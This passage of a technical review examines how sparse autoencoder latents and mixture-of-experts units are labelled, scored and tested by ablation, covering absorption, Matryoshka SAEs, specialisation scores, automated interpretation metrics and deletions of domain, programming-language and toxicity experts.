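The oldest SAE design is the most reproducible but reconstructs worst. Its latents are not necessarily more correct, because a mistake that the training objective rewards may appear with every seed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs of this type as well.

### Repairing the dictionary

More training does not remove the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. They had more success pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, used the latents that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was much more stable and explained almost as much variance, but this method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

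For splitting and absorption, the best-tested remedy is a nested dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first block to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then the first two blocks, and so on:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², with m running over the chosen block boundaries

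Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The formula omits a small extra term for unused latents. In the "short" example, where the activation is s + t, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first block and the "short" latent is in the second. If the general latent is active, the first reconstruction is s, with a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent absorbs the letter and the general latent is inactive, the first reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. The final reconstruction is exact in both cases, so absorption now increases the total loss.

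Bussmann and colleagues fitted SAEs with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents to Gemma 2 2B. At 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same kind. The nested SAE usually needed only one latent to identify a first letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew, while those of other designs often got worse.

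That is a big improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, but some of the problem remains. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), nested dictionaries still show a "soft" form of absorption, in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the narrow one strengthens. A researcher who sets an activation threshold could still miss the same cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that earlier hierarchical SAEs do not identify which narrow latent belongs under which general one, and that matching latents by similarity can produce false pairs. Researchers also still have to choose the block boundaries.

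### Whether experts avoid these problems

The number of experts is also a designer's choice, and nothing about language implies that a layer should have 128 parts. But once the model exists, it computes with those experts. SAEs trained with different seeds divide the same model differently, whereas mixtures trained with different seeds are different models, so each set of experts can be the correct division of its own model even if the sets differ. If they did differ, researchers would have to label every new model from scratch, but this wouldn't cast doubt on the division itself.

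A similar point applies to absorption. When the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the model still represented the letter, so the gap was only in the dictionary. But if an expert that usually handles closing brackets does not run on some of them, the model processed those brackets differently. A label can still be wrong about the exceptions, and there is reason to expect exceptions, because only a few experts can run on each token and load balancing moves tokens away from popular experts.

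Adding experts does not guarantee that each one will be narrower. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that removing one expert raised the loss more in models with fewer experts, while the size of each expert made no difference. Experts in a large set may be partly redundant, but removing one would also raise the loss less because each handles fewer tokens. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found similar duplication in SAEs that are themselves divided into experts, where different experts often learned overlapping or identical latents.

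Monet's expert count is particularly hard to interpret as a measure of how fine its units are. Its 262,144 experts are pairings of 1,024 halves, much as nine coloured shapes are pairings of three colours and three shapes. If the halves have clearer meanings than the experts, labelling every expert would repeat the mistake of replacing "blue" and "square" with "blue square".

No published work seems to test whether retraining a language model from a different seed produces experts with the same functions. The nearest evidence concerns weights. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops a way to reorder the experts of independently trained models so that they line up. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) summarises work of this kind as showing that such models end up in the same region of low loss once aligned. If averaging the weights of two aligned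 models raises the loss only slightly, their experts probably correspond to some extent. Showing that matched experts do the same job would still require comparing the tokens they receive and the outputs they produce.

*PRISM* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using a vision model. It trained a mixture of experts to imitate several teacher models, and once the experts were matched across seeds, every run showed the same broad pattern of which experts served which teacher. But the teachers gave the experts ready-made groups to specialise in, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

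Similar performance across training runs does not show that the runs learned the same units, so this has to be tested directly. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model with five seeds and found that the loss on most text collections varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. For SAEs, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible latents. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also reports that different routing designs reach the same quality.

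Routing settles within a single training run. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* measured how often a token kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next in an 80-million-parameter mixture with 64 experts. Agreement rose from about the 1 in 64 expected by chance at the start to above 90% in the second half of training. The final assignment therefore develops from a nearly random one, which makes it more interesting to test whether runs with different seeds reach similar assignments. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that because routers are linear, tokens share experts when their internal vectors are similar. If so, the result will depend largely on whether two runs arrange those vectors alike.

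### The grain of late-layer experts

If 64 experts share all the text, one would expect each to cover a broad subject such as biology. Herbst and colleagues tested this with a specialisation score. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters, using the vectors with which the model scores possible next tokens. They repeated this for 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, from broad subjects down to themes as narrow as bees and honey. Over a million tokens, they then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters, P, with its layer's average, Q:

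score = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between an expert's mix of clusters and its layer's mix is 0 if the two are the same, and approaches 1 if the expert handles clusters that the rest of the layer rarely handles. An expert that handles few tokens can look specialised by chance, so the score was also calculated for a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random.

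Herbst and colleagues computed the specialisation score for the tokens that the router sends to an expert, and again for the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. In OLMoE, specialisation by incoming tokens had one peak in the early layers and a stronger one in the middle. Specialisation by promoted tokens rose sharply in the late layers, where the score was far higher for 5,000 clusters than for 10. They conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets, rather than represent whole subjects.

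The order of the scores is weak evidence by itself, because merging clusters can never raise this divergence. A finer grouping will therefore score at least as high whenever its clusters fit inside the broader ones. The size of the gap is more informative, because an expert for all of biology, with the usual mix of words within biology, would score about the same at both levels. A large gap therefore counts against broad subject experts.

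An expert with two unrelated tasks can score higher when the clusters are finer, which is the pattern Herbst and colleagues found, so that pattern doesn't show that each expert has one narrow task. Suppose a layer's tokens are divided equally among opening brackets, closing brackets, animals and plants, and one expert promotes only closing brackets and animals, half the time each. Its score is 0 with two broad clusters, punctuation and living things, and 0.31 with all four clusters. It is plausible that real experts have unrelated tasks too, since an average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, and closing LaTeX brackets make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text.

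Wang and colleagues report that in deeper layers, semantically unrelated inputs activate nearly identical sets of experts. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings could hold, because texts about law and about football both contain commas, word endings and conjunctions, and experts that handle these would run on both. That would support the view that late experts don't divide text by subject, but it would leave open how many operations each one performs.

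### Meanings that depend on two units

A unit can also look simple on its own and take part in a code that nobody notices. In a comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post about building SAE-like experts into a language model, a reader raised this objection with two units and three animals:

- (10, 0) means dog
- (0, 10) means cat
- (10, 10) means bird

Later layers could easily decode this. A neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) from the two activations a and b responds only to dogs, ReLU(b − a) only to cats, and ReLU(a + b − 10) only to birds. Someone who labelled each unit on its own, using its clearest examples, might call them "dog" and "cat" and miss that the two together also represent birds.

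The objection applies to any units trained on prediction loss, because the model can always lower the loss by putting more meanings into combinations of units, which its later layers can learn to decode. An SAE is trained to reconstruct fixed activations, so it can represent a bird as dog plus cat only if the model's activation for a bird is close to the sum of its activations for a dog and a cat. The reader therefore suggested training the units to match a fixed target, such as the outputs of a larger model, but noted that one might then as well fit transcoders.

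Many such codes are possible. The post's model can use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that there could be superposition between experts.

The post's author proposed testing pairs of experts that are often active together by comparing their rate of joint activity with the product of their separate rates. If dogs, cats and birds each make up 1% of tokens, a unit for dogs and cats and a unit for cats and birds are each active on 2%. Both are active on 1% of tokens, which is 25 times the 0.04% expected if they were independent.

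The test can fail in both directions. Units with perfectly clear meanings can be related, such as one for the name "Lily" and one for female names. If they are active on 0.1% and 2% of tokens respectively, they are active together on 0.1%, which is 50 times the product of their frequencies. Some architectures also build in a dependence. In Monet, selecting one half activates several composed experts together, whatever they mean.

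Two units that form a combination code can also coincide exactly as often as independent units would. Suppose one unit is active on dogs and birds and the other on cats and birds. If dogs and cats each make up 9% of tokens and birds 1%, each unit is active on 10% of tokens and both are active on 1%, which is the product of their rates. The rates are therefore useful for finding pairs to examine, but a researcher also has to read the texts on which both units are active and check whether those texts share a meaning that neither unit has alone.

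## Labelling the units and scoring the labels

A researcher can read the texts for a few dozen units, but a dictionary may have a million latents, so automated interpretation uses language models to do the reading. An explainer writes a short description of each unit from texts that activate it, and a judge tests the description on new texts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this procedure and estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200. The same procedure works for experts, but some steps have to be set up differently.

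### Collecting texts and writing the description

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. These figures fell to 15% and 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data, so a latent without a label may be meaningful but rarely active in the chosen corpus.

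Experts are hard to label because each one runs on so much text. Herbst and colleagues used 2 million tokens, split into passages of 32. An average OLMoE expert runs on an eighth of the tokens, or 250,000. They ranked the passages by the expert's highest activity on any token and kept the top 40 of about 62,500. The peaks in those passages are only 40 of the expert's 250,000 tokens, so a label could fit all of them and still miss most of what the expert does.

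Choosing only the strongest examples also affects the labels of latents. Paulo and colleagues found that this often produces concise, specific descriptions that fail to cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range covers more, but the explainer sometimes writes a description too vague to be useful.

The explainer then looks for a pattern. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 passages with the active tokens marked and their activation values listed. A latent's direction never changes, so the value captures nearly all of its contribution on a given token. An expert's output can change direction, but the measure of its activity, routing weight times output length, leaves direction out. An expert could push the prediction towards a closing bracket on one token and towards a verb on another, with the same activity on both.

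Herbst and colleagues therefore also gave the explainer the three next tokens that the expert's output promoted most at each peak. These tokens can help when an expert's inputs look unrelated but its outputs look related, though they can also mislead the explainer. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B promoted almost exclusively Chinese tokens, which the researchers suspect contributed to its poor label.

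Some latents would also be easier to label if the explainer saw the tokens they promote. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its label scored only 0.6. Showing the explainer promoted tokens for experts but not for latents would give experts an advantage unrelated to the units themselves.

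### Choosing negative examples and scoring

The judge needs some texts that should fit the description and some that should not. In detection, it predicts whether a whole passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the unit. A description that names the right token but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. In simulation, an older method, a model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

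Most passages can serve as negatives for a latent. If a latent were active on one token in 256 and tokens were independent, about 12% of 32-token passages would contain an active token. For an average OLMoE expert, the figure would be 99%. The expert would run at least once in nearly every passage, so a researcher has to find negatives in another way.

Herbst and colleagues took the negative passages from the top passages of other experts in the same layer. This makes the test harder for vague labels. If several experts in a layer are most active on code, the label "computer code" will fit some of the negatives, and its score will fall. But the expert being tested may also be active on a negative passage, and then the judge loses a point for a correct answer.

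Random negatives, the usual choice for latents, are easier to reject. Suppose a latent responds only to closing brackets in LaTeX, and the explainer labels it "LaTeX". Few random web passages contain LaTeX, so this label would separate the activating passages from the random ones almost perfectly. Using LaTeX passages on which the latent is inactive as negatives would show that the label is too broad.

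### What the scores for whole experts mean

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts. They randomly split each expert's 40 passages into 20 for the explainer, 10 positive examples for the judge, and 10 negative examples for judging other experts. Gemini 3 Flash was both explainer and judge. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Some labels are very narrow. For example, one expert in a late Qwen3 layer responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games.

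A judge that answered yes to all 20 passages would have an F1 of 0.67, so 0.8 is closer to a trivial answer's score than it sounds. A judge could score 0.8 with, for example, eight hits, two misses and two false alarms. With so few passages, turning just one of those misses into a hit would raise the score to 0.86.

Herbst and colleagues attribute Qwen3's higher scores to its sparser routing. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in size, training data and number of experts.

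The explainer labelled one expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. The expert was also active before ordinary verbs such as "pull", "do" and "call", so the judge accepted only one of the ten positives. The judge made no false alarms, and the F1 was 0.18. The expert probably does have a describable role, but the label was too narrow.

Another case is harder to interpret. In 11 of an expert's 20 passages, the active token was the "i" of "i.e.", and the explainer described the expert as completing common abbreviations. But the expert also acted on "j" before "ungle", on "An" before "swers", and on drive letters before a colon. Herbst and colleagues blame the explainer for missing the rarer cases. A better label, such as "short fragments with a predictable continuation", might have covered all of them, or the expert might do several unrelated things. The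 F1 of 0.46 is compatible with both explanations.

Latents have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring written explanations makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the latent.

The larger gap in the expert study is that it has no baseline. Herbst and colleagues did not put SAE latents, dense layers or random groups of neurons through the same procedure. Their scores are good evidence that people can describe what most experts do when they are most active, but the scores can't show that experts are easier to label than latents.

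### MoE-X neurons against an SAE

Yang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder latents with neurons inside the experts of MoE-X, their mixture of experts with ReLU neurons. They sampled 1,000 units from each model and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that did not. They took ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, which makes the test more demanding than using only the strongest passages, because the label also has to fit weak activations. The same Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and judged the labels.

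The small MoE-X matched an SAE fitted to GPT-2 small in detection accuracy, and the medium MoE-X beat it. Matching an SAE is a good result for neurons, which are usually polysemantic. The medium model's advantage is weaker evidence because that model uses more than four times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small, and Yang and colleagues did not fit an SAE to a model of similar size. The SAE also reads from a different site, the residual stream after layer 8, whereas the medium MoE-X's units are feed-forward neurons in layer 16.

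Model size alone may raise label scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that scores for SAE latents increased with model size even when the model's weights were random. They suspect that the larger dictionaries fitted to larger models have more specific latents, which are easier for a judge to recognise. An SAE on GPT-2 medium, or on the medium MoE-X itself, would have been a fairer comparison.

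### Native coordinates and latents on the same vector

Mankash and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used the same judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score native coordinates and SAE latents on the same 768-number vector, the feed-forward layer's output just before the model adds it to the residual stream. The native coordinates came from all 19 layers of three models: a dense model, a standard mixture of experts, and their own MoWE, in which each expert writes one output coordinate. The SAEs covered every layer of the dense model and MoWE, but not the standard mixture of experts.

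For each unit, they took 1,024 unseen sequences and kept only the token in each sequence where the unit was most active, so that one sequence could not supply several of the top examples. The judge wrote a description of the unit from the 20 passages with the strongest activations, then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted each of the next 20. The raw score, r, is the average rating divided by ten.

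There are no negative passages in this test, so a vague description could score well on everything. To correct for this, Mankash and colleagues also rated each unit's passages against a description written for a different unit in the same layer. Call this score q. They define

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

The denominator is the room left for improvement above the borrowed description. Specificity is 0 if a unit's own description fits no better than the borrowed one, and 1 if it fits perfectly. For the output coordinates of the standard mixture of experts, r is 0.630 and q is 0.495, so

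specificity = (0.630 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.135 / 0.505 ≈ 0.27

The raw score of 0.630 looks respectable, but a description of some other coordinate would already have scored 0.495.

Each row below covers 1,900 units, 100 from each layer. The last column gives the specificity of the same layer output after a random rotation of its axes.

| Units scored | Raw score r | Borrowed description q | Specificity | Specificity of rotated axes |
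| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, output coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts, output coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE, output coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| SAE latents, dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 | 0.390 |
| SAE latents, MoWE | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 | 0.388 |

Of the three sets of native coordinates, those of the standard mixture of experts had the highest raw score and the lowest specificity. The reason seems to be code, which made up half of the training data and 56% of the top passages for these coordinates. A description such as "source code" fits many of them. MoWE's coordinates had more varied top passages, and 39% were code. When the researchers rotated MoWE's axes, the share of code rose to 60%, and borrowed descriptions fitted much better.

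Code probably does not fully explain the standard mixture's low specificity. In smaller models trained only on scientific text, borrowed descriptions hardly fitted, with q below 0.09. The standard mixture's coordinates still had a specificity of only 0.193 in the layer tested, compared with 0.388 for the dense model, and their raw score was also lower.

The units in that row are output coordinates, not experts, so their scores do not show that standard experts are hard to label. All 38 experts that the router selects for a token can write to every coordinate, so there is no reason for a single coordinate to reflect what any one expert does. The coordinates were no more specific than random axes, as expected if the useful divisions in the model do not follow its coordinates. Whole experts in the same model might get excellent labels, as they did in the models that Herbst and colleagues studied,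 but Mankash and colleagues did not score them.

In MoWE, a label for a coordinate is also a label for its expert. MoWE's coordinates scored 0.148 higher on specificity than the dense model's coordinates (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.204). They scored only 0.035 higher than latents from the dense model (interval −0.002 to 0.070), which suggests that MoWE's coordinates and the latents are comparable.

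Fitting an SAE improved label scores by 0.114 for the dense model (interval 0.068 to 0.158) but by only 0.032 for MoWE (interval 0.003 to 0.062). A researcher who already has a MoWE model would therefore get only slightly better labels from an SAE, though it would also supply more units.

These results depend considerably on the measure. In an earlier 10-layer pilot, Mankash and colleagues subtracted the raw score of rotated axes from each method's raw score. MoWE's coordinates scored 0.257 on that measure, against 0.155 for latents from the dense model. For the final models, the same subtraction gives MoWE 0.601 − 0.633, or about −0.03. Its advantage appears only after the correction for borrowed descriptions. The correction is reasonable, since the rotated axes got their high raw scores from vague labels, but it also penalises some clear units. For example, a coordinate that detected all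 source code would have an accurate description but low specificity, because that description would also fit the passages of every other coordinate that peaks on code.

The SAEs could also have been stronger. Each was trained on about 12 million vectors, while the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens. On average, 52% of the latents for the dense model and 70% of those for MoWE were dead (almost never active). The scores cover only live latents, so they measure the quality of those latents' labels but not how much of the dictionary is usable. In contrast, the judge could label all but 30 of MoWE's 14,592 coordinates.

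The type of SAE matters at least as much as the choice between native units and latents. In a separate test on the dense model's residual stream, top-k SAEs had a specificity of 0.506, while SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty reached only 0.332, below the 0.417 of random axes at the same site. The two kinds of SAE also differed somewhat in how many latents were active. If Mankash and colleagues had used only SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, native coordinates would have looked far better than latents.

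The study scored one trained checkpoint per design, and the largest model had 364 million parameters. The confidence intervals come from resampling layers and units, so they don't include variation between training runs. A single language model wrote and graded all the descriptions, and human raters might rank the units differently.

### How much the procedure affects a score

Published scores are unreliable for comparing SAEs with one another, let alone for comparing latents with experts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer, or the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on all four scoring methods and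 in both models.

To measure how well individual latents kept their scores, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps the same score when the procedure changes, and an ICC near 0 means that the differences between latents do not last. These are the values for detection, the most stable method overall:

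| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly changes how latents rank by score, but scoring them on different passages changes the ranking almost completely. The ten best-scoring latents from one sample of passages were about as likely to reappear in another sample's top ten as latents picked at random. Some of the change between corpora could be legitimate, since a latent for Python functions may look incoherent on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the change between samples from the same corpus. Fuzzing scores, however, were unreliable even when only the wording changed, with intraclass correlations of 0.24 and 0.27.

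A low ICC can also arise when all the latents are about equally good, because small fluctuations then determine their ranking. The average scores were much more stable than the rankings. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

This is reassuring for averages over many units scored with one procedure, as in the MoWE study. That study also provides a rough check, because it scored randomly rotated axes twice for two of the models, with results of 0.375 and 0.390 for the dense model and 0.384 and 0.388 for MoWE. The difference of about 0.035 between native MoWE and latents from the dense model is a little more than twice the dense model's gap of 0.015.

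The evidence is less reassuring for anyone relying on the label of one particular expert. Each score from Herbst and colleagues rests on a single split of 40 passages. Nobody seems to have repeated the labelling of experts with fresh draws, although this would take few resources. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend such repetition as the default check for latents, and ask that papers report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.

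### Good labels for untrained models

A high label score might also reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by fitting SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

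In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Detection scores, where reported, were also similar for the two versions. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A network with random weights still preserves information about the identity of its input tokens. It produces similar vectors each time the word "cat" appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The explainer labels the latent "the word 'cat'", and the label scores well. A further control by Heap and colleagues supports this account. When they gave every occurrence of every token a fresh random vector, so that "cat" no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance.

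They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was usually lower and did not grow with depth. So SAE latents from trained models do differ from those from random models, but the average label score does not reflect this difference.

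In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the labelling procedure partly explained them. This is compatible with the conclusion of Heap and colleagues, who say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs capture only what a random transformer contains. Latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so a score that excluded them, or gave more credit for concepts spread over many tokens, might better separate trained from random transformers.

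Experts need the same control, because an untrained router still computes its scores from the token's vector. In early layers it would therefore tend to send every occurrence of a word to the same experts. An expert's 40 strongest passages might all contain one of a few words, and an explainer could get a high F1 by listing those words. The MoWE study's rotated axes don't test for this, because they come from a trained model and show only whether its own axes are better than others. Labelling the experts of an untrained OLMoE, with the same passages and judge, would show how much of the typical score above 0.8 depends on what the experts have learned.

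## Testing the labels by removing or changing units

A label can fit all the texts that activate a unit and still be wrong about what the unit does. Later layers may not use the unit's output, or the unit may have an effect that those texts don't reveal. For example, ablating the latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B revealed that the model also used it to identify the word's first letter.

Researchers test a unit's label by removing or changing the unit and measuring how the model's predictions change. If an expert closes LaTeX brackets, removing it should make closing brackets less likely inside LaTeX and change little else. Routing records can't replace this test. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), Engmann and colleagues found that no measure of observed routing predicted how much removing an expert would harm the model.

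### How to remove an expert or a latent

Take the earlier layer with router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two active experts, whose output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). A researcher can remove expert 1 in several ways:

| Intervention | New output |
| --- | --- |
| Delete its term and leave the other weight alone | 0.27 E₂(x) |
| Delete its term and rescale the remaining weight to 1 | E₂(x) |
| Bar it from selection and let the router choose again | 0.73 E₂(x) + 0.27 E₃(x) |

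Deleting the term alone isolates what expert 1 contributed, though the layer's output may then be smaller than later layers normally receive. Rescaling avoids that but also amplifies expert 2. Rerunning the router without expert 1 nearly triples expert 2's weight and activates expert 3, so a change in the prediction could come from any of the three experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses this last method, setting the unwanted expert's score just below the lowest score in the layer and then recomputing the selection and the routing weights. This is suited to finding out how the model would run without the expert, but deleting the term alone is a cleaner way to test a label.

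For a latent, the equivalent is to subtract its contribution from the real activation:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

This keeps the reconstruction error ε in place. The alternative is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with the latent set to zero:

x′ = x̂ − zᵢdᵢ = x − zᵢdᵢ − ε

If a researcher removes a latent from the reconstruction x̂ and runs the model on the result, the model loses the reconstruction error as well as the latent, and either loss could cause a fall in performance. The researcher therefore also needs to run the model on x̂ with nothing removed. The difference between the two runs is the effect of removing the latent.

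In steering, the researcher strengthens a unit by adding a multiple of the latent's direction, or of the expert's output, and checks whether the model's text then matches the label more closely.

A unit's label may still be correct even if removing the unit changes nothing. If two experts can both close brackets, the model may still close them when one is removed. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* repeats a warning from earlier work that ablation misses many relevant parts when a model has this kind of redundancy.

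### Deleting a domain of knowledge

Park and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of removals, in which they tried to delete one domain of knowledge at a time from four models. They used MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, and grouped its 57 subjects into 14 domains such as biology and law. A Monet expert counted as a biology expert if its routing probability on biology was at least twice that on any other domain. They then deleted all the biology experts and tested the model on every domain.

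The twofold rule selected an average of 2.2% of Monet's experts per domain, ranging from 0.7% for the "other" category to 7.5% for history. For Gemma 2, Park and colleagues assigned the 262,000 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary to domains by their activation values. For a dense LLaMA model, they assigned neurons by their outputs, which selected about 6% of neurons per domain. Routing in OLMoE was too even for any expert to meet the rule, so they instead counted how often each expert was the most active one.

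Averaging their results over the 14 deletions gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Units removed | Domain they belonged to | Other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monet experts | −2.66 | −0.18 |
| OLMoE experts | −4.91 | −2.21 |
| LLaMA neurons | −2.23 | −1.09 |
| Gemma Scope latents, compared with the original Gemma 2 | −4.18 | −3.97 |
| Gemma Scope latents, compared with Gemma 2 running on the SAE | −0.27 | −0.05 |

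In the original comparison for Gemma Scope (fourth row), accuracy on biology fell by about 4 to 6 points whichever domain's latents Park and colleagues suppressed, which makes the latents look imprecise. They attribute this broad damage to incomplete reconstruction, and their appendix shows that reconstruction error accounts for nearly all of the damage. Inserting the SAE without suppressing any latents already lowered average accuracy by 3.91 points. If they had kept the error term, inserting the SAE would have left the model unchanged.

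The last row uses the right baseline, which changes the criticism. Suppressing the latents did almost no collateral damage, but it also removed hardly any knowledge. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.72 points with the mathematics latents off, and accuracy on biology rose by 0.19 points with the biology latents off. The selection rule may have picked latents that respond to a subject's vocabulary without helping the model answer questions about it. The intervention may also have been smaller than the Monet deletions, which reached every layer. Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that it replaced activations at one site or a few.

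Monet's own result is a success for native units, since the deletions hurt the intended domain about 15 times as much as the others. The number of deleted experts does not explain the damage, because removing 7.5% of all experts to delete history lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.21 points.

But the deletions left most of the knowledge in place. The biology score fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, and guessing would score 25%, so the model kept 70% of its margin over guessing. In mathematics the model started at 25.3%, so it had almost no margin to lose. The engineering set has only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.14 points amounts to six questions. The averages are more reliable than the result for any single domain.

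This table does not support ranking the four kinds of unit, because the models differ in baseline knowledge and in the share of units removed, and OLMoE's experts were chosen by a weaker rule. One OLMoE expert also does far more of its model's computation than one Monet expert, so deleting it is a less precise intervention, whatever its label.

The experiment also tests domain assignments rather than written descriptions. Some of the assigned experts that Park and colleagues show look odd. One "biology" expert responds to the fragment "tort" in "tortoise", "tortilla" and "torture", and an "economics" expert responds to the start of "Obama" and of "Insider". Tens of thousands of such experts can selectively affect one subject as a group even if many of them are poor units individually.

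### Programming languages and toxic text

The effects were much larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code, assigned experts to six languages by the same twofold rule, and deleted one language's experts at a time. They measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts:

| Language deleted | Before, % | After, % | Change | Average change in the other five |
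| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Here the number of experts removed clearly doesn't explain the result. JavaScript lost the most experts, 11% of the total, but was affected least, while Python lost under 4%.

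It is less clear that the model forgot how to program in Python. In the printed examples, the damaged model continues the opening of a Python function with shell commands or code that looks like C. A program in the wrong language fails every test, even if the model could still have worked out the solution. Two of the deleted Python experts respond to the word "from" at the start of an import line and to the quotation mark before a formatting command. Experts of this kind may keep the model writing in Python's syntax, so deleting them would greatly reduce its success on Python tests while affecting little else. If so, they have a useful causal role, but "Python knowledge" is the wrong label for it.

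Park and colleagues correlated each expert's routing score with the toxicity of the text and deleted the experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then had the model continue each difficult prompt 25 times and recorded the worst toxicity score. On toxic prompts, deleting 4.1% of experts lowered the average worst score from 0.795 to 0.657, while average accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks stayed at 0.478. Deleting 14.4% lowered the toxicity score to 0.552 and accuracy to 0.467. On a second collection of prompts, deleting 1.4% of experts made no difference, but deleting 5.4% lowered the score for hateful prompts from 0.642 to 0.504.

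The correlations used to select experts were modest, at about 0.35 for the clearest examples. One selected expert responds to swear words with letters replaced by asterisks, but another responds to diseases and infections. The experiment had no control with randomly deleted experts, and removing a seventh of all experts could make text blander in many ways. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they wouldn't show whether the milder continuations still made sense.

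### Attribution in standard experts

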